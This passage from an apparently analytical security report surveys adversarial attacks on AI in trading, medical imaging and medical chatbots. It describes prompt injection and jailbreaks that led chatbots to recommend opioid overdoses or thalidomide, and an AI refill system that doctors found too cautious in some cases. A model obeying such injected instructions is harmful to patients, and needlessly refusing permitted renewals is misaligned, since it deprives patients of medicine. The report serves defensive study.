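Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, attacked models that predict price movements from the order book. They limited the attack by the size and cost of the orders an attacker would have to place, which suits trading far better than limiting the change to each number in the input. Small additions to the book could still produce wrong predictions. However, the experiments used recorded market data, so they couldn't show whether other traders would fill the false orders or whether an exchange's surveillance staff would investigate.

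Unlike most attackers in this report's other sectors, spoofers have to leave evidence, because the exchange keeps all orders, including cancelled ones, and records which account placed each one. Prosecution is therefore a real deterrent, although it usually comes years later and doesn't return the money at the time of the trade.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. US authorities later said that large sell orders from Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, had helped push prices down. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, but how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed. The official inquiry, published years before his arrest, put more weight on one very large automated sale.

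The effect of the halt is easier to assess than the cause of the fall. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the main share-index future for five seconds, after which its price stopped falling and began to recover. The pause did not require anyone to identify false orders or find out what had gone wrong in a program. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes because the pause covered only the future. US exchanges have since added price limits for individual shares.

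### False news and programs that read it

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost about $136 billion within minutes. It recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House denied the report. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported the Syrian government, claimed responsibility, and US prosecutors charged two alleged members in 2016.

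Commentators at the time blamed programs that scan headlines for alarming words. The speed of the fall makes that plausible, but human traders read the same tweet, and prices alone can't distinguish their trades from the programs'. Such a program also wouldn't need a learned model, since a fixed rule could tell it to sell when "explosion" and "White House" appear together. The $136 billion was mostly a loss on paper. Holders who did nothing recovered it within minutes, while those who sold at the bottom lost money to other traders.

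The fall was about 1 percent, far short of the 7 percent that triggers a market-wide halt, and a quick denial ended it. Something similar happened by accident on 7 April 2025, when a mistaken report that the US would pause new tariffs for 90 days briefly sent share prices up sharply. Most of the gain disappeared after the White House denied the report.

Trading programs that use language models to process news give attackers more ways to manipulate them than programs that rely on keyword lists. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a trading program that combined a price forecast with a language model's rating of headlines as good or bad for a share. Their attacker had no access to the program and could alter headlines on only one day. The alterations changed the model's input but were invisible to human readers. Over a 14-month test on real market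 data, the worst attack lowered the program's annual return by 17.7 percentage points.

This attack clearly deceived a learned model, and people reading the same page would have noticed nothing. The attacker must be able to alter a headline that the program reads, which in 2013 required a stolen Twitter account. Ordinary software can provide part of the fix by removing hidden text and look-alike characters before the model reads the headline, but that wouldn't help with a plain lie from a trusted account.

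*TradeTrap* (2025) tested language-model agents that research shares, choose a strategy, keep track of their holdings and place orders. The researchers interfered with one part of an agent at a time, again using past US share prices. Small changes to a single part could lead the agent to put far too much money into a few shares and take large losses. Zeng and colleagues worry about this kind of amplification, where one model's output triggers further automated decisions with little chance for a person to step in.

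Neither test included the controls around a real trading desk. US brokers must check orders against size and credit limits before they reach an exchange. A limit on how much of a portfolio can go into one company's shares would also contain the worst *TradeTrap* failures, provided the agent can't change the limit or the record of its holdings. A false headline that causes a trade within the limits would still cost money.

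### The Binance theft

The attackers spent five months getting into the systems of Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), which describes the incident report the company published on 3 November. The table follows that article, with the last column added to separate deception of people from misuse of software.

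| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the attackers deceived or misused |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. | A person |
| September | A second engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded a coding test from an invented company. It contained malware. | A person |
| 20 October | The attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. | Access rights, and possibly a learned model |
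| 29 October | They used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises transfers. | Software that accepted the credentials |

Binance noticed the June infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, adds that this first engineer clicked on a malicious advertisement while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. The article's headline blames "vibe coding", the practice of having AI write software from plain-language requests. That seems unfair, since an advertisement for any other popular program would have worked just as well.

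The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies the accusation.

The theft is relevant to attacks on AI only because of the internal AI tool. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element. The rest, he said, was a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he said. He also called the theft the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a victim's own AI.

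Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, instead stressed that AI is helping attackers when he spoke at the Oxford Union, according to Ingham (2026) in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*. His view is compatible with Segal's. Landymore says AI may have produced the personal photos and videos that helped the fake recruiter win the engineer's trust, though Binance's report leaves this unclear. Segal's point would hold even if AI did produce them, because fraudsters were running fake job interviews long before they could generate the pictures.

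It is less clear whether the attackers deceived the AI tool. The tool's logs would settle the question, but Segal says only that the attackers used it "as part of reaching two more engineers' computers", and Constantin gives no more detail. They may have planted text that the tool then followed, which would be prompt injection, or they may have given it instructions from the engineer's own account, in which case the tool may have worked as Binance intended. The second seems more likely, since they already controlled a computer with legitimate access and had less need to trick the tool. If so, even perfect resistance to adversarial inputs would have made no difference, but narrower permissions might have.

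Segal's main advice is to run unfamiliar code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted afterwards. He says this "removes the entire attack". It would probably have stopped the attack through the coding test in September, but an attacker who found another way in could still have used the broad permission. He also wants companies to promise not to punish staff who report a mistake made while job hunting. Without that promise, someone who suspects that a fake interview infected a work laptop has a strong reason to keep quiet, which is one way that incidents go unreported. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance.

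### What limited the Binance loss

The attackers moved quickly, taking 233.46 million XRP, one of the larger cryptocurrencies, from five internet-connected wallets within four minutes. FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), a Chinese translation of an early analysis by the security firm Blockaid, describes a single transaction worth about $2.5 billion and transfers from ten more wallets in the next 12 minutes. Blockaid's software raised an alarm in under two minutes, but the alarm alone could not stop the transfers.

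The early accounts also differ on how the attackers authorised the transfers. Blockaid concluded that they had a copy of a wallet's private key, the secret code that approves its payments. Binance reported in its *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, that it had found no evidence of a leaked key and that the attackers had submitted withdrawals through a service they had reached from an engineer's laptop. The distinction matters for defence because a withdrawal limit inside Binance's own service can restrain someone who misuses that service, but not someone who has taken the key and can sign payments elsewhere.

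If Binance's account is right, such a limit would cap the theft at the permitted rate multiplied by the time until someone stops withdrawals. With a hypothetical limit of $10 million a minute, an attacker could take at most $120 million in 12 minutes. The limit would work only if the stolen credentials couldn't be used to change it, and customers would wait longer for withdrawals on busy days. Exchanges could also require a second person to approve unusually large transfers. Any controls Binance had in October didn't stop a transfer of $2.5 billion.

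Other companies froze or intercepted some of the money after the theft. Tether and Circle issue stablecoins, tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar, and can freeze tokens in a particular wallet. FintecDaily reports that they froze about $2.4 billion within two hours. By 3 November, according to Constantin, companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or roughly 45 percent of the estimated loss. The FBI asked exchanges to block payments from a list of the thieves' addresses, but Greig describes thousands of apparently automated transactions that moved the funds and obscured where they came from. The thieves were converting most of the funds to Ether, which, like several of the other stolen coins, has no issuer who can freeze it.

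Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals and promised to cover the losses itself. Brooks (2026) reported in *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* that the company has since repaid its users and that its emergency fund stood at about $500 million in early December.

Binance has also rebuilt the affected systems and withdrawn the engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). It is spending more on AI-enabled detection too, which may trigger alarms sooner. Prosecution, which ended Coscia's spoofing, is much less useful here. Coscia traded through his own company, Panther Energy Trading, on an exchange that US courts could reach, whereas the FBI attributes this theft to people working for a foreign government.

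## Medical scans: tampered images in a hospital and in the laboratory

The motive for altering a medical scan is less obvious than for the Binance theft. The Binance thieves took something they could sell, whereas someone who alters a scan profits only if a doctor, insurer or court acts on it.

### Who would want to alter a scan

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, looked mainly at billing. US insurers were already using learned models to screen claims, and some doctors were shaping claims to get them paid. In upcoding, for example, a clinic bills for a more expensive service than it performed. The Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised doctors treating obese patients not to bill for metabolic syndrome, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It suggested billing instead for the conditions that make up the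 syndrome, such as high blood pressure. This is harder to condemn than upcoding, because every code on the claim is true.

Finlayson and colleagues expected the same to happen with images. An insurer might pay for removing a mole only after a model has checked a photograph of it for cancer. A dishonest clinic might first send a picture of someone else's mole. If the insurer started checking whose mole it was, the clinic could make invisible changes to the right patient's photograph. It could also photograph the mole at an angle that the model misreads, and fraud would then be hard to prove. They also imagined a drug company altering scans taken after treatment to make a trial look successful.

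An intruder in a hospital's systems who wanted to kill a patient could do it more easily by altering the patient's record than by altering a scan. They could change a dose or delete an allergy without any AI. Samuel Finlayson made a similar point in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019): "There's way more effective ways to kill a person." Altering a scan is more useful for insurance fraud, because an insurer asks for the image precisely when it doesn't trust the written claim. Altering the scan before anyone reads it also has an advantage over altering the record, because the radiologist then writes the false report in good faith and it agrees with the image.

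### The CT-GAN experiment

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested whether an attacker could tamper with CT scans, which combine many X-ray slices into a three-dimensional image. They used generative adversarial networks, in which one model learns to produce images that a second model can't distinguish from real ones. One network learned to fill a small gap in a lung scan with a tumour, and another learned to fill it with healthy tissue.

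The study tested the hospital's network and the radiologists separately. With the hospital's permission, the researchers entered its radiology department at night and took 30 seconds to connect a small device to the CT scanner's network. They scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images, which the network sent in readable form. Within ten minutes the device also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff. These were failures of ordinary computer security and did not involve a learned model.

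In the other test, three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience read 80 lung scans from a public research collection. They didn't know that the researchers had added tumours to 30 of the scans and removed tumours from another 30. The radiologists then learned about the attack and read 20 more scans, ten of them altered. In the table, each radiologist's reading of each altered scan is counted separately. The counts after the warning are calculated from the published percentages.

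| Alteration | Fooled before the warning | Fooled after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours added | 89 of 90 (99%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Tumours removed | 81 of 90 (90%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |

Mirsky and colleagues report a 94 percent success rate for removals before the warning, but their patient-by-patient results add up to 81 of 90, or 90 percent. Their figures of 70 and 90 percent after the warning are averages that include an AI screening model's results. In the first round, the radiologists were right in 59 of 60 readings of the unaltered scans, so the alterations clearly caused the errors.

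The warning helped much more with added tumours, probably because these gave the radiologists something to inspect. The warning also led them to call some genuine scans fake. Fifteen readings per row is too few for a precise error rate, but it is hard to dispute that the radiologists failed to spot the tampering before they were warned.

CT-GAN's main advance was automation. Skilled hand editing could already deceive radiologists. Ridley, in *Image editing software poses data integrity risk*, describes a Korean study in which radiologists failed to identify CT images retouched with commercial software. When the CT-GAN researchers instead had a program paste copied tumours into scans, a radiologist who knew to look for fakes spotted all ten. CT-GAN could make a convincing change without an artist, in the short time between a scan and its reading.

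### Can radiologists recognise a synthetic scan?

Later studies used newer image generators, and most had more readers. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test with 17 radiologists in six countries. When they didn't know the study's purpose, only 41 percent spontaneously noticed X-rays generated by ChatGPT. Once they knew, their average accuracy in telling real X-rays from synthetic ones was 75 percent, and individual scores for the ChatGPT images ranged from 58 to 92 percent. More experienced radiologists did no better. Some fakes had telltale signs, such as overly smooth bones and unusually clean fractures.

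Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, asked four radiologists to label each X-ray as real or AI-generated. The radiologists caught 56 percent of the fakes made from a written description alone, but only 34 percent of those made by adding disease to a real, healthy X-ray. The lower figure is more relevant to hospitals, where an attacker would start from a patient's own scan. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists had accuracies of 49 and 52 percent on synthetic MRI scans, no better than guessing, and labelled most images as real.

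False alarms are a problem here, as in fraud detection, because nearly every scan is genuine. The radiologists in the study by Wang and colleagues wrongly suspected 7.6 percent of real X-rays. If a hospital's radiologists performed the same way on 100,000 X-rays, ten of them altered, they would raise about 7,600 false alarms and catch three or four fakes.

### From pixel noise to plausible X-rays

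CT-GAN changes what the scan shows, so it can fool both doctors and software, whereas attacks on image classifiers usually aim to fool only the software. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on models in three medical fields using small changes to pixels. In one example, a classifier was more than 99 percent confident that a mole was benign. After changes too small for a person to see, it was 100 percent confident that the same mole was malignant.

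This kind of noise has no medical meaning, and filters can sometimes remove it. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (August 2026) instead used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures. Their attack adjusts the generator's text input until the redrawn X-ray misleads the classifier. It needs white-box access to the classifier.

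The table gives AUC, the measure used earlier for loan models, on which random guessing scores 0.5. The single-disease task is detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The pixel attack is the many-step gradient search described earlier.

| Classifier | Task | Unaltered | Pixel noise | Redrawn X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | atelectasis | 0.793 | 0.453 | 0.389 |
| ResNet | atelectasis | 0.756 | 0.745 | 0.565 |
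| EfficientNet | atelectasis | 0.678 | 0.663 | 0.403 |
| DenseNet | many diseases | 0.832 | 0.564 | 0.488 |
| ResNet | many diseases | 0.781 | 0.503 | 0.453 |
| EfficientNet | many diseases | 0.799 | 0.496 | 0.444 |

A clinician read the redrawn atelectasis images the same way as the originals in 95.9 percent of cases, but this fell to 73.8 percent in the task with many diseases. In the other quarter of those cases, the redrawing had apparently changed the visible signs of disease, so a classifier that changed its answer may not have been wrong. The study also seems to have relied on a single clinician.

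The redrawn images did more damage than pixel noise in every row, but the noise attacks look suspiciously weak. They left visible patterns on the X-rays and still barely affected ResNet on atelectasis. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (November 2026), Loughzali, Reki and colleagues drove the AUC of their own classifiers to zero by changing each pixel by at most one step on a 0-to-255 brightness scale. The two studies used different models and images, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, the chest X-ray study's evidence that redrawn images look natural is stronger than its evidence that they do more damage than well-made noise.

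Adversarial training was the best defence that Pal and colleagues tried, but it only partly worked. When redrawn, correctly labelled X-rays made up 75 percent of the training data, EfficientNet's AUC under attack rose from 0.444 to 0.536. The model had scored 0.799 on unaltered images, so this recovered about a quarter of the loss. Smoothing or compressing the images raised AUC by about 0.02 at most.

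### Attacks on newer image models

In many recent medical models, a component called a tokenizer first converts the scan from pixels into a sequence of codes. Another model can then rebuild an image from the codes and classify it, classify the codes directly, or use them to answer questions about the scan. Loughzali and colleagues attacked four tokenizers using chest X-rays, retina photographs and pictures of skin lesions. The table shows the average AUC for MedITok, a tokenizer trained on medical images.

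| Attack on MedITok | Codes changed | AUC from rebuilt image | AUC from codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.954 | 0.919 |
| Aimed at the diagnosis | 81% | 0.000 | 0.744 |
| Aimed at the codes | 99% | 0.923 | 0.239 |
| Aimed at the codes, with no reward for pushing further once a code changes | 99% | 0.951 | 0.868 |

A developer who tested only one use of the codes could miss a total failure in the other. Counting changed codes would also be misleading, because the last two attacks changed almost all of them and only one did serious damage. The damage depended on how far the attack moved the model's internal description of the image.

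The attack on the codes requires the tokenizer's published parameters but no knowledge of the diagnosis or of the model that uses the codes. It also worked on LLaVA-Med, a research model that answers questions about medical images. When the attack's budget was four times larger, only 1 percent of the model's answers on a set of 99 remained correct, compared with 98 percent under the weaker attack in the table's last row. LLaVA-Med reported advanced diabetic eye disease in a healthy retina and called a malignant lesion benign.

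It also described a retina as an abdomen showing the liver, which any doctor would notice. This method doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong answer results, so it suits sabotage better than fraud. None of six defences fixed every failure.

*Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacks systems that look up similar cases before writing a report. In these systems, a retriever compares the patient's X-ray with a library of text and passes the closest matches to a language model. Medusa alters the X-ray so that the retriever fetches reports of a disease the patient doesn't have. It is a transfer attack, so the attacker needs only to submit an image. It therefore fits the insurance motive better than an attack that requires breaking into a hospital.

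The researchers altered 100 normal chest X-rays to try to produce false reports of pneumonia. With the smallest changes to the images and LLaVA-Med writing the report, they succeeded 98, 48 or 14 percent of the time, depending on the retriever. With changes 16 times larger, the rates were 99, 93 and 87 percent. Shang and colleagues report a success rate of over 90 percent, but that figure describes favourable settings. Half of the library for this task consisted of pneumonia reports, which probably made a false match easier to cause than in a more varied collection.

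### What these attacks would meet in a hospital

These studies and the security warnings that followed them contain no confirmed case of malicious tampering with a patient's scan, though some cases may have gone unnoticed or unpublished. The website AI Security Wire describes several hundred altered chest X-rays at a hospital trust, but it withholds the AI vendor's name, and no available source confirms the account. Yisroel Mirsky predicted in an interview published by JD Supra that scan tampering would "likely become a more evident issue" within two to four years, but this has not happened so far, at least publicly.

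Lack of access is unlikely to be the main reason. Mirsky and colleagues found 842 image archive servers exposed to the internet in a quick search, and a supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them its hospitals didn't encrypt scans on their internal networks. Criminals do attack imaging systems, but apparently for other purposes. Digital Health Insights' *How attackers weaponize DICOM files to breach health systems* (2026) describes attackers hiding malicious software in image files to steal data. Criminals also target radiology departments with ransomware, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026). Locking a hospital out of all its scans is a simpler way to demand money than altering a few.

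A radiologist who reads a scan without relying on the software's answer should catch many attacks that fool only the software. This gives less protection where a model decides which scans a doctor sees first, because a false "normal" could delay the reading. Even a second radiologist would probably be little help against CT-GAN. The readers in that experiment agreed closely with one another, and two people who look at the same altered file are likely to make the same mistake.

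Earlier scans offer more independent evidence. Benoit Desjardins, a radiologist who studies image security, advises colleagues who suspect tampering to check whether the findings fit the patient's earlier images and medical history, as Radiology Business reports. A tumour that vanishes without treatment should raise more suspicion than a new one, because real tumours also appear between scans. CT-GAN's makers found they could simulate growth from one scan to the next. An intruder who controls the archive might alter the older images too. A repeat scan on a separate system or a biopsy would be harder to fake, though an unnecessary biopsy harms the patient. The radiologists thought a third of the added tumours needed an immediate biopsy or surgery.

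### Signing images at the scanner

A digital signature can reveal tampering that no radiologist could see. When the scanner creates an image, it calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a secret key. The radiologist's software recalculates the hash and checks it against the signature. An intruder who alters the scan without the key can't produce a valid signature for the altered version. Finlayson and colleagues proposed a simpler form, in which the hospital stores the hash securely when the image is captured and checks the image against it later.

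This defence works equally well against noise, redrawn X-rays and added tumours, however realistic the fake is. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already supports signatures. But Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital archive use them, and in 2026 RSNA was still recommending signatures at capture. One obstacle is that a hospital has to issue, store and recover keys for many machines. Desjardins also said in Healthcare Innovation's *Imaging Systems Vulnerable to Cyberattack* that manufacturers never implemented many of DICOM's security features because they assumed images were safe.

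A signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since the scanner signed it. It would expose changes made by a device like the one in the hospital test, which sat between the scanner's workstation and the archive. It wouldn't help if malicious software on the workstation altered the image before signing, or if a clinic photographed the wrong patient's mole. The software that analyses the scan must also check the signature, or an attacker could still alter the copy that the AI model receives.

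## Medical chatbots: the Utah prescription pilot and tests of false instructions

A digital signature protects a scan because the hospital can trust the scanner that made it, but much of a medical chatbot's input is typed by patients and has no such trusted source. An attacker may also be able to alter the patient's messages, hide text in an image or tamper with the model's training data. The harm depends on how the chatbot's answer is used. Most medical chatbots only give advice, but one in Utah prepares prescriptions.

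### What the Utah system may do

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system take part in routine prescription renewals. Doctronic, a New York start-up that also runs an online clinic, built the system. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI products under supervision. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, sets out the terms.

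A patient first proves their identity through an outside verification company and photographs their pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the photograph, matches the name and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a US network that shares pharmacy records. The chatbot then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit its clinical guidelines, the order goes to the patient's pharmacy, labelled as AI-generated. The system must pass complicated cases and conflicting records to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for one.

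The system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a clinician has already prescribed it and it is on a list of about 190 medicines. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs such as opioids. But the list includes drugs, such as the blood thinner apixaban, that can do serious harm if a patient's condition has changed.

Doctors check less of the system's work as the pilot advances:

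| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One | first 250 | every decision, before the order reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | next 1,000 | every decision, afterwards |
| Three | all later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The sampling in phase three is better at catching ordinary errors than attacks. A sample will reveal a mistake the system makes often, but a single manipulated renewal would have at most a one in ten chance of review, and the patient might already have the drug by then.

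Doctronic must send the state monthly figures on approvals, refusals and how often doctors agreed with the system. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of, and the state can end the pilot at any time. The agreement's cybersecurity clause is mainly about preventing data leaks. It requires the company to keep test systems separate and check that nobody has altered its software, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether a user can mislead the chatbot. Doctronic's own safety plan includes a second AI model that reviews every conversation.

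### The test of Doctronic's public chatbot

Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI, tried to mislead Doctronic's public chatbot in January, shortly after the pilot began. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reported the results in March. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, said the chatbot was among "the easiest things that I've broken in my entire career". It accepted false medical guidance and, based on it, tripled the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin, recommended methamphetamine as a treatment and spread false claims about vaccines.

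Mindgard says it alerted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying the problem was resolved. It wrote again on 27 January to say the flaws remained, and Doctronic closed that request too.

Doctronic replied that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said that the Utah version reads medications from the patient's records, checks doses against outside databases and can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. A researcher might persuade the chatbot to say it would prescribe something else, he said, but the rest of the software would not act on that. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

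The state largely agreed with Doctronic. On its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports "hard stops" against dispensing controlled drugs. It also concluded that the safeguards greatly reduce the likelihood of harm to "typical users", which is an odd standard for a security test because attackers are not typical users.

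The reply is convincing about OxyContin because a fixed drug list in ordinary software doesn't depend on the model detecting false instructions. Mindgard achieved model-level success against the public chatbot, but published no evidence that a false prescription reached a pharmacy. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends limits of this kind, which allow a model to take only the actions its task requires. It also recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, such as changing a medical record, whereas the pilot would stop requiring advance approval after phase one.

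The drug list doesn't establish whether a permitted renewal is still safe. That judgment depends partly on the patient's answers, and a false answer could hide bleeding in someone who takes apixaban. Patients could tell the same lie to a human doctor, but most have little reason to. Pavelle joked that he didn't know of "a large black market for statins", the common cholesterol drugs. But the list attached to the agreement includes a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. Someone with an existing prescription might want to keep renewing it after a doctor would have stopped.

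In their replies, the company and the state describe how they designed the pilot system, which is weaker evidence than an independent attempt to break it. An outside team could settle much of the disagreement by attacking a copy of the Utah system with invented patients and counting the improper orders it produced.

### False information in the doctor's notes

Doctronic's public chatbot also prepares notes for doctors. Most of Mindgard's manipulations lasted only as long as the conversation, but SC Media reports that the researchers found a way to make false content persist in a clinical note. A doctor might trust a summary from the company's own software more than the same claim from a stranger on a video call.

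Whether the doctor would notice depends on who planted the falsehood. If someone else had tampered with the conversation, the patient would probably contradict the note when the doctor asked about it. A patient who had planted it would confirm it, and the doctor would need outside records to discover the lie. Pavelle told Axios that Doctronic's doctors don't prescribe controlled drugs, whatever a note contains, which removes a patient's most obvious motive for lying. A false history could still lead to the wrong treatment with a drug that isn't controlled.

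The same problem limits what the pilot's early results can show. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the rest, the reviewer wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors supported the renewal 97 percent of the time, based on the information the AI had gathered. These figures are decent evidence about the system's judgement when the information is true, but they don't measure how often the information was false or incomplete. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small.

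Doctors considered the system too cautious in 31 percent of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more requests. That change would help patients who need their medicine, but it would also leave an attacker with fewer refusals to get past.

### The dispute with the medical board

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, and that without one, patients may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

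The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also told the board that it should have discussed such a letter in a public meeting. Neither side mentioned deliberate manipulation, although Axios had published Mindgard's results the month before.

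The state then made some concessions. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and adding screening questions and doctor visits for patients on certain blood thinners. It also wanted Doctronic to delete a claim in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records but not require it, since many Utah adults have no regular doctor. Its reasons were medical, but outside records would also make it harder to mislead the chatbot about a patient's history.

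In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose renewals without a doctor's prior approval until independent evidence showed they were safe. It also warned that automation bias, the tendency of doctors to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, would weaken even the full review in phase one. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot was a doctor and that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

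The pilot was still in phase one in August, according to Fierce Healthcare. By then the state had started an independent review of the results and formed a working group with the board. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the board, Utah officials list one drug as removed and ask for help judging about 40 proposals for new pilots.

Sources differ on how closely doctors will check decisions in phase two. Fierce Healthcare describes a 10 percent sample, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. A 10 percent sample would have the same weakness against attacks as the one planned for phase three.

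### Altering a patient's messages

Mindgard's testers misled the chatbot in their own conversations. Another danger is that someone else alters an honest patient's message. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated patients in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in JAMA Network Open.

The researchers wrote 12 scenarios, including patients with a cough or toothache and a pregnant patient with nausea. In the attacked versions, they tried to make the model recommend something unsuitable, such as the opioid oxycodone for the cough, or thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for the pregnant patient. They ran every scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without the attack, for a total of 108 attacked dialogues and 108 controls.

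Each dialogue had six turns. The hidden instruction arrived with the patient's request for treatment in the third turn, and the model made its main recommendation in the fourth. The patient then asked about safety, and the model gave follow-up advice.

| Model | Unsafe main recommendation | Unsafe follow-up advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
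| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three, attacked | 102 of 108 | 75 of 108 |

Only 4 of the 108 controls produced an unsafe main recommendation, so the injected text clearly caused most of the bad advice. Five of the 12 scenarios concerned red ginseng, a herbal supplement that is less alarming to recommend than thalidomide. Excluding those five barely changes the result, as the attack succeeded in 57 of the remaining 63 dialogues.

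In the opioid scenarios, the models gave unsafe follow-up advice in 18 of 36 attacked dialogues and 10 of 36 controls, so some of that advice would have been unsafe even without an attack.

Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. In October 2025, the researchers tried a revised attack on the thalidomide scenario with three flagship models. It succeeded in all five runs on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The controls produced no unsafe recommendations. Five runs per model on one scenario show that the attack can work, but they are too few to rank the models. The results also don't show that Claude had become more vulnerable, because both the model and the attack had changed.

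The 2025 rates may not apply to the newer models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released. Mindgard's January 2026 test is more recent, but press accounts of it don't give a success rate or name the model behind the chatbot.

### The access such an attack needs

An attacker must get between the patient and the model to alter the patient's message. Lee and colleagues suggest this could be done through a malicious browser extension, a compromised plug-in or tampering with the connection to the model. They write that prompt injection needs no privileged access. This is true of some forms but not really of the one they tested, because the attacker needs control of software that handles the patient's conversation, though they don't have to break into the hospital or the AI company.

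An attacker with that control may not need to fool the model, because a browser extension that can rewrite the patient's question can usually also rewrite the answer on the screen. Even a model that resisted every hidden instruction would not prevent this. Fooling the model helps the attacker mainly because the model may then keep defending the bad advice when the patient asks whether it is safe.

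An attack through a document needs less access, because the attacker would only have to get text into something the model later reads. Goh and colleagues describe instructions hidden in a web page or an imported clinical note, which a model might read while answering a question or preparing a summary. The attacker couldn't rewrite the model's answer directly, so the model's own resistance matters more. Lee and colleagues discuss this route, but their experiments put the instructions in the patient's messages, so their success rates don't measure how often document attacks work.

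### Instructions hidden in medical images

Images can carry instructions too. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models that process both images and text. They used one image from each of 18 patients with confirmed cancer, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and microscope slides. They made 594 attempts to get the models to overlook the cancer, putting instructions in the accompanying text, the image itself or a preceding image.

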